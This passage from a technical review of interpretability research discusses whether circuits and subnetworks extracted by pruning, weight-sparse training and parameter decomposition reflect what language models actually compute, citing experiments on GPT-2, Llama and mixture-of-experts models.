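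Limiting how many neurons are active is another way to get small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the probability was still 95% of that. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach the same level, and the median was 12.

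These numbers are less dramatic than they look because most of the model's 40,960 neurons were already outputting zero. At most 40 are active at any one token. The attention layers also stay intact, and each circuit accounts for only one prediction.

### What single weights do

When so few weights remain, studying what each one does becomes practical. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete one MLP weight and find the passages in a body of text where the model's predictions change most. They show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function might return "true" whenever the current word is "import" or "from".

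To test a function, the researchers delete the weight everywhere except where the function returns "true". Keeping the weight at only those positions must undo at least 75% of the damage caused by deleting it everywhere, and keeping it at only the other positions must undo no more than 25%. The function also fails if it returns "true" at more than half of all positions, since otherwise a function that always returned "true" would pass. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function still works, on average, over ten new samples of text.

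| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the four models ranked in the same order every time.

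One weight in the quote-closing circuit shows why some weights fail the test. It stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, below the passing score of 0.75, because you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. A function that also used the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83. Functions of this kind can't express a role that depends on meaning or on distant text, so the true share of interpretable weights may be higher than measured.

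Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested every weight inside the running model, so a function that passes their test describes when a weight matters in that model. It doesn't show what the weight computes or whether the weight would be useful in an extracted piece.

### What the pieces borrow

All the extracted pieces run without the full model, but they differ in what they take from it and in how much they can do.

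| Piece | What it takes besides the selected parts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than piece of GPT-2 small (García-Carrasco and colleagues) | Embeddings; averages over prompts for the task | Supplies one number in a fixed sentence |
| Bigram subnetwork of Pythia 1B (Chang and Bergen) | Embeddings, output conversion and layer normalisation | Makes a rough guess at the next token in any text |
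| Quote-closing circuit (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) | Embeddings; averages over all training text; two fitted numbers for the output | Chooses between two closing marks |
| "Eat" circuit (Korznikov and colleagues) | Embeddings and all attention layers | Makes one prediction |

The bigram subnetwork has the widest use and borrows the most from the full model in proportion to its size. The embeddings and output conversion of Pythia 1B contain about 200 million weights, so the 1.4 million selected weights make up less than 1% of the program that runs. The quote-closing circuit borrows the least information about its task. The average over all Python code and the scale and shift applied to every string contain no information about which mark opened a particular string. But the circuit is scored on only two possible answers, so it never has to recognize that a string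 is ready to close.

The search for the quote-closing circuit also had far fewer options than a search over single weights, like the one for the bigram subnetwork. A million nodes allow only about 2^210 choices of 12. The quote-closing circuit is the best of these examples of a standalone mechanism that training built, but it comes from a model trained to have such mechanisms. For ordinary models, the strongest case is the Mary-and-John piece, with its single template.

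### Larger models and open-ended tasks

None of these pieces can write a sentence. To extract an ability that produces whole texts, researchers have mostly used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. When researchers delete an expert, the router selects from those that remain, so the pruned model needs no stored averages.

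Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, extracted translation models from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers of 32 experts each. They had the model translate between English and four other languages, recorded how much weight the router gave each expert, and deleted the least used experts. They kept more experts in layers where the router treated the languages differently, which are mostly near the input and the output. They scored translations between English and five languages with an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1.

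| Experts removed | Weights left | Score without retraining | Score after training on 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | – |
| 50% | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | – |
| 68.75% | 7.8 billion | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | – | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | Fails on every input | 0.871 |

Three of the five scored languages (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not used to choose the experts, so the method had not just picked out experts for particular languages. As a control, Martin and colleagues deleted the most used experts instead, and this harmed translation more than deleting random experts did.

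When pruning goes too far, the model tends to loop or produce malformed output, but the translations it completes are often still good. Martin and colleagues infer that the short retraining mainly restores stable behaviour rather than teaching the model to translate again. This is plausible because the retraining used only 10,000 examples, but the completed translations may just be the easy ones.

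It is less clear that Martin and colleagues isolated a part of the model for translation. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS can lose about half of its experts and still match its original scores, with much the same pattern in every subject. The 11-billion-weight translator may therefore be a smaller general model. Martin and colleagues tested it only on translation, so what else it can do is unknown. It also keeps all the attention layers. TranslateGemma-4B, a 4.3-billion-weight model trained for translation, scores slightly higher than the full GPT-OSS-20B.

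Personality masks preserve even more of the model's general ability. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes masks that change how Llama-3-8B answers personality questions, for example from an extraverted type to an introverted one. It also reports that the masked models lose at most 1.6% on tests of language understanding and reasoning. Each masked model is therefore still a general model with a different manner, and the personality doesn't exist as a separate piece.

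Researchers can also remove parts smaller than a whole expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) prunes neurons inside the experts and keeps one shared set for all subjects. With 75% of the neurons, six models kept between 90% and 98% of their performance. With 50%, they kept between 44% and 88%, depending on the model and the version of the method. Removing a quarter of these neurons therefore does fairly little harm to a general model, so a small loss after light pruning is poor evidence that the remaining part is specific to one task.

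Some models do use different experts for different subjects. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranked the 256 experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by how much the router used them. The 128 experts used most for code received 81.3% of the router's weight on code, while the 128 used most for Wikipedia text received only 38.0% of the weight on code. Together the two sets contain 198 experts, so they share 58, slightly fewer than the 64 that two random halves would share on average. This makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a much better starting point for extracting a code model than GPT-OSS is for extracting a translation model. However, the percentages measure only how the router distributes its weight, and a model cut down to the code experts would still have to be tested to see whether it can write code and has lost other skills.

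## Is the extracted piece what the model was using?

A piece that runs alone can be a useful small program whether or not the original model ever ran the same calculation. But most researchers who extract one want to learn about the model it came from, and they usually reason like this:

1. The piece does the task with everything outside it ablated.
2. A search would rarely find such a piece in a model that didn't use it.
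3. So the model probably uses the piece.

Anyone can check the first statement by running the piece on enough varied prompts. The second is harder to check, and the conclusion depends on it. In terms of probability, finding a working piece multiplies the odds that the model uses it by

chance of finding one if the model uses it ÷ chance of finding one if it doesn't.

Suppose the search always succeeds when the model uses such a piece. If it also succeeds in 1 out of 100 models that don't, a success multiplies the odds that the model uses one by 100. If it succeeds in 90 out of 100, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. Supermasks in random networks are the extreme case, since those networks have no trained mechanism. But those searches chose among millions of individual weights, and a search over a few thousand neurons might seem much less able to produce a working piece that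 the model doesn't use.

### Circuits for a nonsense task

In February 2026 Drori replicated the OpenAI team's weight-sparse method on transformers trained on short stories. The first task was to continue a phrase such as "when Leo slept," with "he" or "she". The second used two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. On both pronoun tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, as the OpenAI team had found, but on the punctuation task only two of them did. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models did before pruning.

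One check used a task that no model would learn from stories. The right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these prompts right. The real pronoun task, which the model had learned, needed only about 10 nodes for a similar score, but 30 is still very few. The model had presumably learned to tell male names from female ones, so the search only had to find nodes that happened to connect this difference to two arbitrary words. Restricting a search to whole nodes therefore doesn't prevent it from producing a mechanism the model wasn't using, at least when the model already has most of the parts.

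Circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the phrase to the name. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an even average over the phrase mostly reflects the name.

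Individual nodes also changed roles. At the end of the phrase, one node in a circuit for the two-name task indicated the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's value at that position didn't depend on the first name. In a punctuation circuit, one node separated questions from statements, but it didn't do so before pruning.

Ordinary pruning can have a similar effect. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the name circuit remained, but the Name Movers now lowered the score of the right name, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. This pruning harmed the model's general predictions less than removing random heads did, so a standard test of text prediction would not have revealed that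 the Name Movers' effect had reversed.

Drori's last experiment tested pruned circuits on prompts outside the set used for pruning. In that set the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. Drori pruned one model 100 times, with different starting masks and orders of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On same-gender prompts, many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0. The full model gave it 0.81 on average, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name.

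The model may have used the second name a little, since its average on opposite-gender prompts was higher, at 0.89. If so, these circuits would contain a real but minor part of the model's method. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would solve this problem, but only because Drori had thought of the second rule. García-Carrasco and colleagues' Mary-and-John template, in which the right name always comes second, has the same kind of problem.

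### Amplified signals, zeros and averages

Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before the next component reads it. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has a size of 20. The total signal is 5 and the size of the whole stream is √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6, so normalisation reduces the signal to 0.24. Suppose pruning then keeps one of the ten nodes and shrinks the rest of the stream to 0.5. The signal is now 0.5 and the size of the whole stream is about 0.71, so the normalised signal is 0.71. The normalised signal for the right answer is about three times as large as in the full model, even though the signal before normalisation is a tenth as large.

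Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in pruned models. To remove the amplification, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the factors by which it rescaled the stream, and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the larger of two models, the circuits also did better on same-gender prompts, but in the smaller one they did worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so either result may be partly due to lucky or unlucky settings.

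The frozen factors come from the full model's run on the same input, so a circuit that depends on them cannot run on its own.

Drori mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros, because zeros gave much smaller circuits than averages in nearly every comparison. García-Carrasco and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model, so any explanation for the difference is conjecture.

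One likely reason is that the models differ. The weight-sparse design, which Drori's code follows closely, sets all but the largest quarter of the values to zero at many points in the network, so zero is an ordinary value there. GPT-2's later components seem to rely on the average output of earlier ones. The searches also differ. García-Carrasco and colleagues' search compared each removal with the full model's predictions, so it penalized a missing constant immediately. Drori's search adjusted the whole mask at once and rewarded only a good score on the task, so it could settle on sets of deletions whose side effects cancelled or even helped. Finally, zeros shrink the stream more than averages do, which increases the amplification. If this matters much, zeros should lose most of their advantage when the rescaling factors are frozen.

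Setting pruned nodes to zero may therefore be a worse guide to what the model was using than setting them to their averages. Drori came to think that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had around 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the pruning method, which leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand.

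### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran each of its circuits with every other neuron and connection removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

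They then tried to describe what each neuron in these circuits does as a logic gate. A neuron's outputs often fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if every output above 0.2 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only outputs above 0.7 do. The 85 circuits had about 45,500 consistent descriptions in all, an average of 535.8 each.

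When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any working circuit.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. Networks that had to learn several gates at once also had fewer descriptions, though the decline stopped at about four gates. A language model has to fit many skills into its weights, so it may have less room for alternatives than a network trained on one task. But the problem also occurs in GPT-2 small, where Chen and colleagues found two almost separate subnetworks that can each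 do the Mary-and-John task alone.

Several circuits for one behaviour could all be in use, as backup heads are when the main ones fail, so finding another circuit doesn't make the first one false. But a search that stops at the first success may have picked its circuit for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the random starting mask. Preferring the smallest circuit won't always settle which one to choose, since circuits of the same size can differ. Méloux and colleagues suggest that for some purposes the choice may not matter, provided the explanation predicts and helps to control what the network does. Drori's two-name circuits also fail by that standard, because they predict the wrong pronoun for a whole class of prompts.

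### Checking the piece against the full model

A necessity test can rule out circuits made of parts the full model doesn't use, and the OpenAI team's circuits passed one. But the test can't show that the parts do the same job in the full model and the pruned circuit, since a node may matter to each for a different reason.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also defends using averages. Setting a node to its average may push the model into a state it never normally reaches, but this affects the score only if the circuit depends on that node. The disturbance should also hurt performance much more often than it helps, so averages should make circuits look worse than they are. Copying activations between the two prompts of a pair instead would miss the part of the set-or-string circuit that copies the variable's name, because both prompts use the same name.

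The argument about harm is convincing for a deletion chosen at random. But a mask is trained by searching for deletions that help, and Drori's nonsense circuit shows that such a search can find them. Drori reported that circuit with the deleted parts set to zero, so we don't yet know how small a nonsense circuit could be if they were set to their averages instead.

The OpenAI team's most persuasive evidence comes from using the circuit to predict errors in the full, unpruned model. In the circuit for nested brackets, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the full model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did begin closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and its errors tracked the weakening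 of the signal. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, as expected from the circuit. A mechanism that existed only in the pruned model would be unlikely to predict such specific failures in the full one.

The paper concedes that its circuits don't meet the standard of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from 2022 that tests what each part supposedly represents. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), the method makes these replacements:

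- A's output comes from a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
- B's output comes from another input whose second number is greater than 3.
- C's output comes from any input at all.

If the proposal is right, D should still give the same answer. In a deeper network, the method works back from the output and makes such replacements at every step. The network really does produce all the substituted values, so the test avoids the artificial states that zeros and averages can cause. The researchers then measure how much of the network's performance remains.

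Redwood Research ran this test on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Three versions of its explanation preserved between 72% and 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed version preserved the least. It also tested the standard account of induction heads, which is that they continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, this account preserved only 35%. Allowing the heads to use longer matches and several other sources of information raised this to 86%.

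Drori's node for the first name's gender would probably fail such a test. In the full model, its value at the end of the phrase doesn't depend on that name, so a value taken from another prompt would not carry the information the explanation requires. But causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are true of exactly the same test prompts, as "the first name is female" and "the second name is male" are in Drori's pruning set. An explanation that confused them could pass unless it specified which name the node reads.

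An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing while leaving out parts that suppress a behaviour. If those parts only hurt performance on the chosen prompts, ignoring them makes the rest look better than it is. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he still considered it the most reasonable measure available, but doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. Causal scrubbing also needs the full network, because it gets its replacement values by running that network on many inputs. Passing the test can support the claim that a model uses a mechanism, but the mechanism may still be unable to run alone.

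### Removing parts in any combination

Most pruning tests check the network in only one state, with everything outside the circuit removed. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter in the test, even though removing either one alone would change the score by 5. A search over many parts can find large sets whose effects cancel this way.

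A stricter rule requires the circuit to keep working when researchers restore any selection of the supposedly irrelevant parts, at full or partial strength. There are too many selections to test them all. Researchers can test a random sample, which shows how the circuit does in typical cases. They can also run an adversarial search, which uses gradients to look for the selection that does the most damage.

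Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build both kinds of test into a method called parameter decomposition. Neurons and attention heads often do several jobs, so the method looks for new units in the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

weight matrix ≈ subcomponent 1 + subcomponent 2 + subcomponent 3 + …

The subcomponents and a leftover term add up exactly to the original weight matrix. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. It may contain a small share of every weight in the matrix, so a mask that keeps or deletes whole weights could not select it. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share weights.

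A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a number m, where

importance ≤ m ≤ 1.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The method sometimes picks these strengths at random and sometimes searches for the most harmful ones. In both cases, it adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the model's predictions change as little as possible. Further penalties keep the estimates low and favor subcomponents that matter on few tokens, because otherwise the method could mark everything as important.

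*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes an earlier version of the approach, which was designed to find components that add up to the original weights, are simpler than the whole network, and reproduce its output with only a few in use. A later version added random ablation, and Bushnaq and colleagues then added the adversarial search.

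Chrisman and colleagues split up gradients instead of weights. They looked for directions of weight change that alter the output for some inputs and hardly affect it for others. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, their method found five directions, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one of them mainly changed the outputs for inputs containing that feature. They call these directions "subnetworks", although a single direction can involve every weight in the model.

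### A language model split into subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They left the embeddings whole and divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and on average 205 were important at a given token.

Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents left the number in use about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, split their features into narrower ones when they are made larger. The stable number is modest evidence that the subcomponents reflect divisions in the model and not just the method's settings.

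The original model's loss on new text was 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without the leftover term, gave 2.72. Keeping only those with an importance above 0 at each token gave 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after only 11.8% of its training, so the gap is larger than it looks. The decomposition also failed under stronger adversarial searches. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still have a very large effect.

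The prompt "The princess lost" shows what difference the adversarial search makes. The full model continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with random and adversarial ablation and once with an ordinary mask:

| How they chose the subcomponents | Number kept | Probability of "her" with the rest at zero | With the rest at random strengths | With the rest at adversarial strengths |
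|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One carries information that "princess" is female to the next word, and the other responds to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main paths among the 150, so the ordinary mask found something the model uses. But it left out some parts that suppress other predictions. Without them, the small piece is more confident than the full model, which suggests that a score above the full model's should be treated as a warning rather than a success.

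An ordinary mask can also miss a step that the full model depends on. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second layer's attention at that position reduces this to 0.015. In a selection of about 158 subcomponents, with everything outside the selection set to zero, the probability stayed close to 1 whether or not that output was removed. With adversarial ablation instead of zeros, removing the output reduced the probability to 0.021.

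It is an open question how strict the adversarial search should be. Unused parts of a network always interfere with the rest a little, and a strong enough search can find a combination whose total interference breaks even a correct explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing the combinations that somebody might actually want to remove. They have no general rule, and their model is far smaller than those in everyday use.

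It takes a combination of subcomponents to do a task, since each one only turns one input direction into one output direction within one layer. When the other subcomponents are set to zero, the six for "princess" predict "her" using the model's embeddings and its usual operations between layers. They also work for "The lady lost", so they form a small standalone piece, though for a very narrow task.

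On ordinary text, the important combination of subcomponents changes from token to token, and the network that selects it reads the full model's activations, so the original model has to run alongside the decomposed one. Extracting a whole skill would require combining the sets for many prompts into one fixed set and deleting the rest. The method requires that unneeded subcomponents do no harm when they are added back. This is meant to make extraction possible, because a set that works for one prompt should then still work when combined with the sets for other prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for that.

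## Why skills are hard to separate inside a trained network

Ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions, not for using separate parts for different skills, so neurons and attention heads often do several jobs. Skills become entangled when features share neurons, when different tasks need the same parts, and when one skill is built out of others.

### Two features in one neuron

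One reason features share neurons is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, in evenly spaced directions like the corners of a pentagon. Features can share space with little harm if they rarely occur together.

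The smallest case has two features, f and g, each 0 or 1, and one neuron whose output can be negative. The neuron stores h = f − g. One weight doubles h, and two outputs then read the result, F = ReLU(2h) and G = ReLU(−2h). (The doubling comes from an example in Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.)

| f | g | h | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
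| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is right except when both features are on, because they then cancel.

Suppose someone wants to delete g and keep f. Setting the neuron to zero makes both outputs 0 on every input. Replacing its value with a stored average has the same effect if f and g are equally common, because the average of h is then 0. Deleting the weight that doubles h also removes both features. Cutting the connection from the neuron to G sets only G to 0, but the neuron still goes to −1 when only g is on, and g still cancels f when both are on. A single new weight would also bring G back.

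Cutting the connection from g to the neuron would work here only because g has its own connection. In a deep network, g would usually come from earlier neurons that also carry other features.

Adding neurons may not be enough to keep unrelated features from sharing one. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can lead to this sharing even when there are more neurons than features.

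### Interference weights

In the pentagon, the network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored list of numbers points in that feature's direction. When one feature is on at strength 1, its own reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the readings for the two features further away are −0.81. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 turns the four false readings into zeros. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both on at strength 1, their readings are 0.19 each, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so only the absent feature has a nonzero output after the bias and the ReLU.

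Deleting one of the two dimensions would damage nearly all of the features. If only the horizontal dimension remained, the five features would have the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so two pairs would become indistinguishable.

The false readings are a simple case of what Olah and colleagues call interference weights. When a model stores features in superposition at two successive stages, the connections between those features also have to share space. Some of the connections calculated from one feature to another therefore exist only because of this sharing, and they do nothing useful or make the predictions worse.

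Interference weights also occur in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They then multiplied the model's own matrices to calculate about 331 million "virtual weights", which are the direct connections among its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores.

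In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output score raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It usually has little effect because other paths through the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's output, which they call its effectiveness, and removed the least effective ones first. The model's training loss was about 3.3. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The predictions were much worse when only 1% were left, which is roughly the number of weights in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights helped the predictions on average,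 although most of those helped very little.

Most of the 331 million connections can be removed, but the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of weights in the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of units would give a sparser picture. Extraction is also difficult for a more practical reason, which is that no edit to the original weights corresponds to deleting a single virtual weight. Even someone who knew which connections were interference could not remove them from the model one at a time.

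### Skills built on other skills

Some skills are hard to separate because a network learns one by combining others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied this using an artificial task designed to control which skills depend on which.

Each input has four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for its own fixed group of four task bits. In the four simple subtasks, only one control bit is on, and the network has to output whether that bit's group contains an odd number of ones. In the combined subtask, all four control bits are on, and the network has to output whether the four groups together, 16 bits in all, contain an odd number of ones.

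A network can solve the combined subtask by using the answers to the simple subtasks. Suppose the numbers of 1s in the four groups are 1, 2, 3 and 1. The simple answers are then odd, even, odd and odd. Three answers are odd, and three is an odd number, so the total number of 1s, which is 7, is also odd.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five subtasks and 40 on the combined subtask alone, with up to two billion examples. Twenty-seven of the networks trained on the mixture learned the combined subtask, typically within 200 million examples. None of the networks trained on the combined subtask alone learned it.

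Their explanation is that the first layer of neurons learns the simple subtasks and the second combines the four results, so the network never has to discover a rule about 16 bits directly. Two-layer networks did learn faster and succeed more often (27 of 40 runs, compared with 19 for one-layer networks). A one-layer network with as many weights as the two-layer one succeeded in only 16 of 40 runs, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the mixture also helped one-layer networks, which have no second layer to combine results, so the explanation can't be complete.

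If the combined skill uses the simple ones, a subnetwork that keeps the combined skill must also keep the simple ones, and deleting any of them would break the combined skill. The subnetwork could still leave out unrelated skills. It is unclear how common such strong dependence is outside artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from large amounts of text before learning to drive.

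### Cutting out one of two skills

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks to test whether unrelated skills can be separated. Each family had three simple subtasks and their combination, and the two families used different task bits. They then tried to keep the first family's combined skill and remove the second's. They ablated each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the first skill changed, and deleted the neurons whose ablation changed it least.

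Accuracy on the first skill fell quickly during pruning, but another 1,000 steps of training on that skill often restored it. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. However, a little training could often recover some of the second skill too, even in networks pruned as far as the first skill allowed. Some neurons mattered to most subtasks in both families.

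The amount of the second skill that survived pruning varied greatly with the random seed. In some networks, pruning for the first skill permanently removed the second, while in others trained on the same data, the two remained entangled. Successfully separating the skills in one network is therefore only weak evidence that they can be separated in another.

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the first combined skill, this time minimising

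loss on the skill + λ × (length of neuron 1's weights + length of neuron 2's weights + …).

Group lasso penalizes the length of each neuron's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This tends to push all of a neuron's weights to zero together, so a skill gathers in fewer neurons. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, the network could be pruned much further without losing the first skill, but the second could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

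This result is useful to anyone who wants a narrow network, but it doesn't show that the original network contained a separable part. The extra training moved the first skill into fewer neurons and erased what that skill didn't need. In this respect, the extra training resembles the OpenAI team's weight-sparse training.

### Looking for a "Python part" in Llama

Michaud and colleagues next tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model from Meta, into a smaller model that only has to predict Python code. They deleted MLP neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, then trained what was left on Python files. They compared the results with new models of various sizes. Some were trained on Python from random weights, and others were trained by distillation, to imitate the predictions of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

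For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python better than either kind of new model. Pruning had also beaten distillation for small networks that read handwritten even digits. The pruned models had a head start because they inherited weights from a model already trained on a huge amount of text. The comparison is useful for somebody who already has such a model, and Michaud and colleagues present it that way.

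Their control experiment, in which they pruned Llama at random, gives better evidence of what is inside the model. At first, random pruning did more damage than deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, but the difference disappeared with further training. In one comparison, both versions lost half of their MLP neurons and 20% of their residual stream dimensions. By step 5,365, the model pruned by relevance had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

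If Llama kept its knowledge of Python in a particular set of neurons, random pruning would have deleted about half of them, and the model should have taken longer to recover. It did not, which is evidence against a "Python part" made of whole neurons. The pruned models' success also isn't evidence that anyone found such a part, since random pruning produced equally good models. Martin and colleagues' translation models are different, because deleting the experts that GPT-OSS used most for translation did more harm than deleting random ones.

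However, Michaud and colleagues only estimated each part's relevance from gradients, because testing every part of Llama separately would have taken too long. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the "targeted" choice of dimensions was almost random. The evidence about neurons is better, but a more accurate method might still find a set of neurons whose removal has lasting effects. Python may also be too broad a skill for this experiment, because predicting a Python file requires English for the comments and some knowledge of the program's subject.

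### Networks that do keep functions apart

Other experiments have found parts that separate quite well. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with one input specifying which operation to perform. They then froze the weights and trained a mask for each operation to select the weights it needed. The two masks shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. When only the weights for one operation were kept, an ordinary feedforward network tended to carry out that operation even when the input asked for the other. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were apparently harder to separate.

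They also trained networks to do two separate additions, a + b and c + d, with different inputs and outputs for each. A single adding mechanism could have done both, but the networks mostly learned addition twice. When they removed every weight in the mask for the first sum, the feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right, but only 20% of the first. The recurrent network got 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first.

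Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise but don't reuse what they have learned, and that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on similar operations. A function with its own inputs and outputs may therefore be easy to isolate, but the network may contain a second copy of it. In that case, extracting one copy doesn't remove the ability or show everything that produces it.

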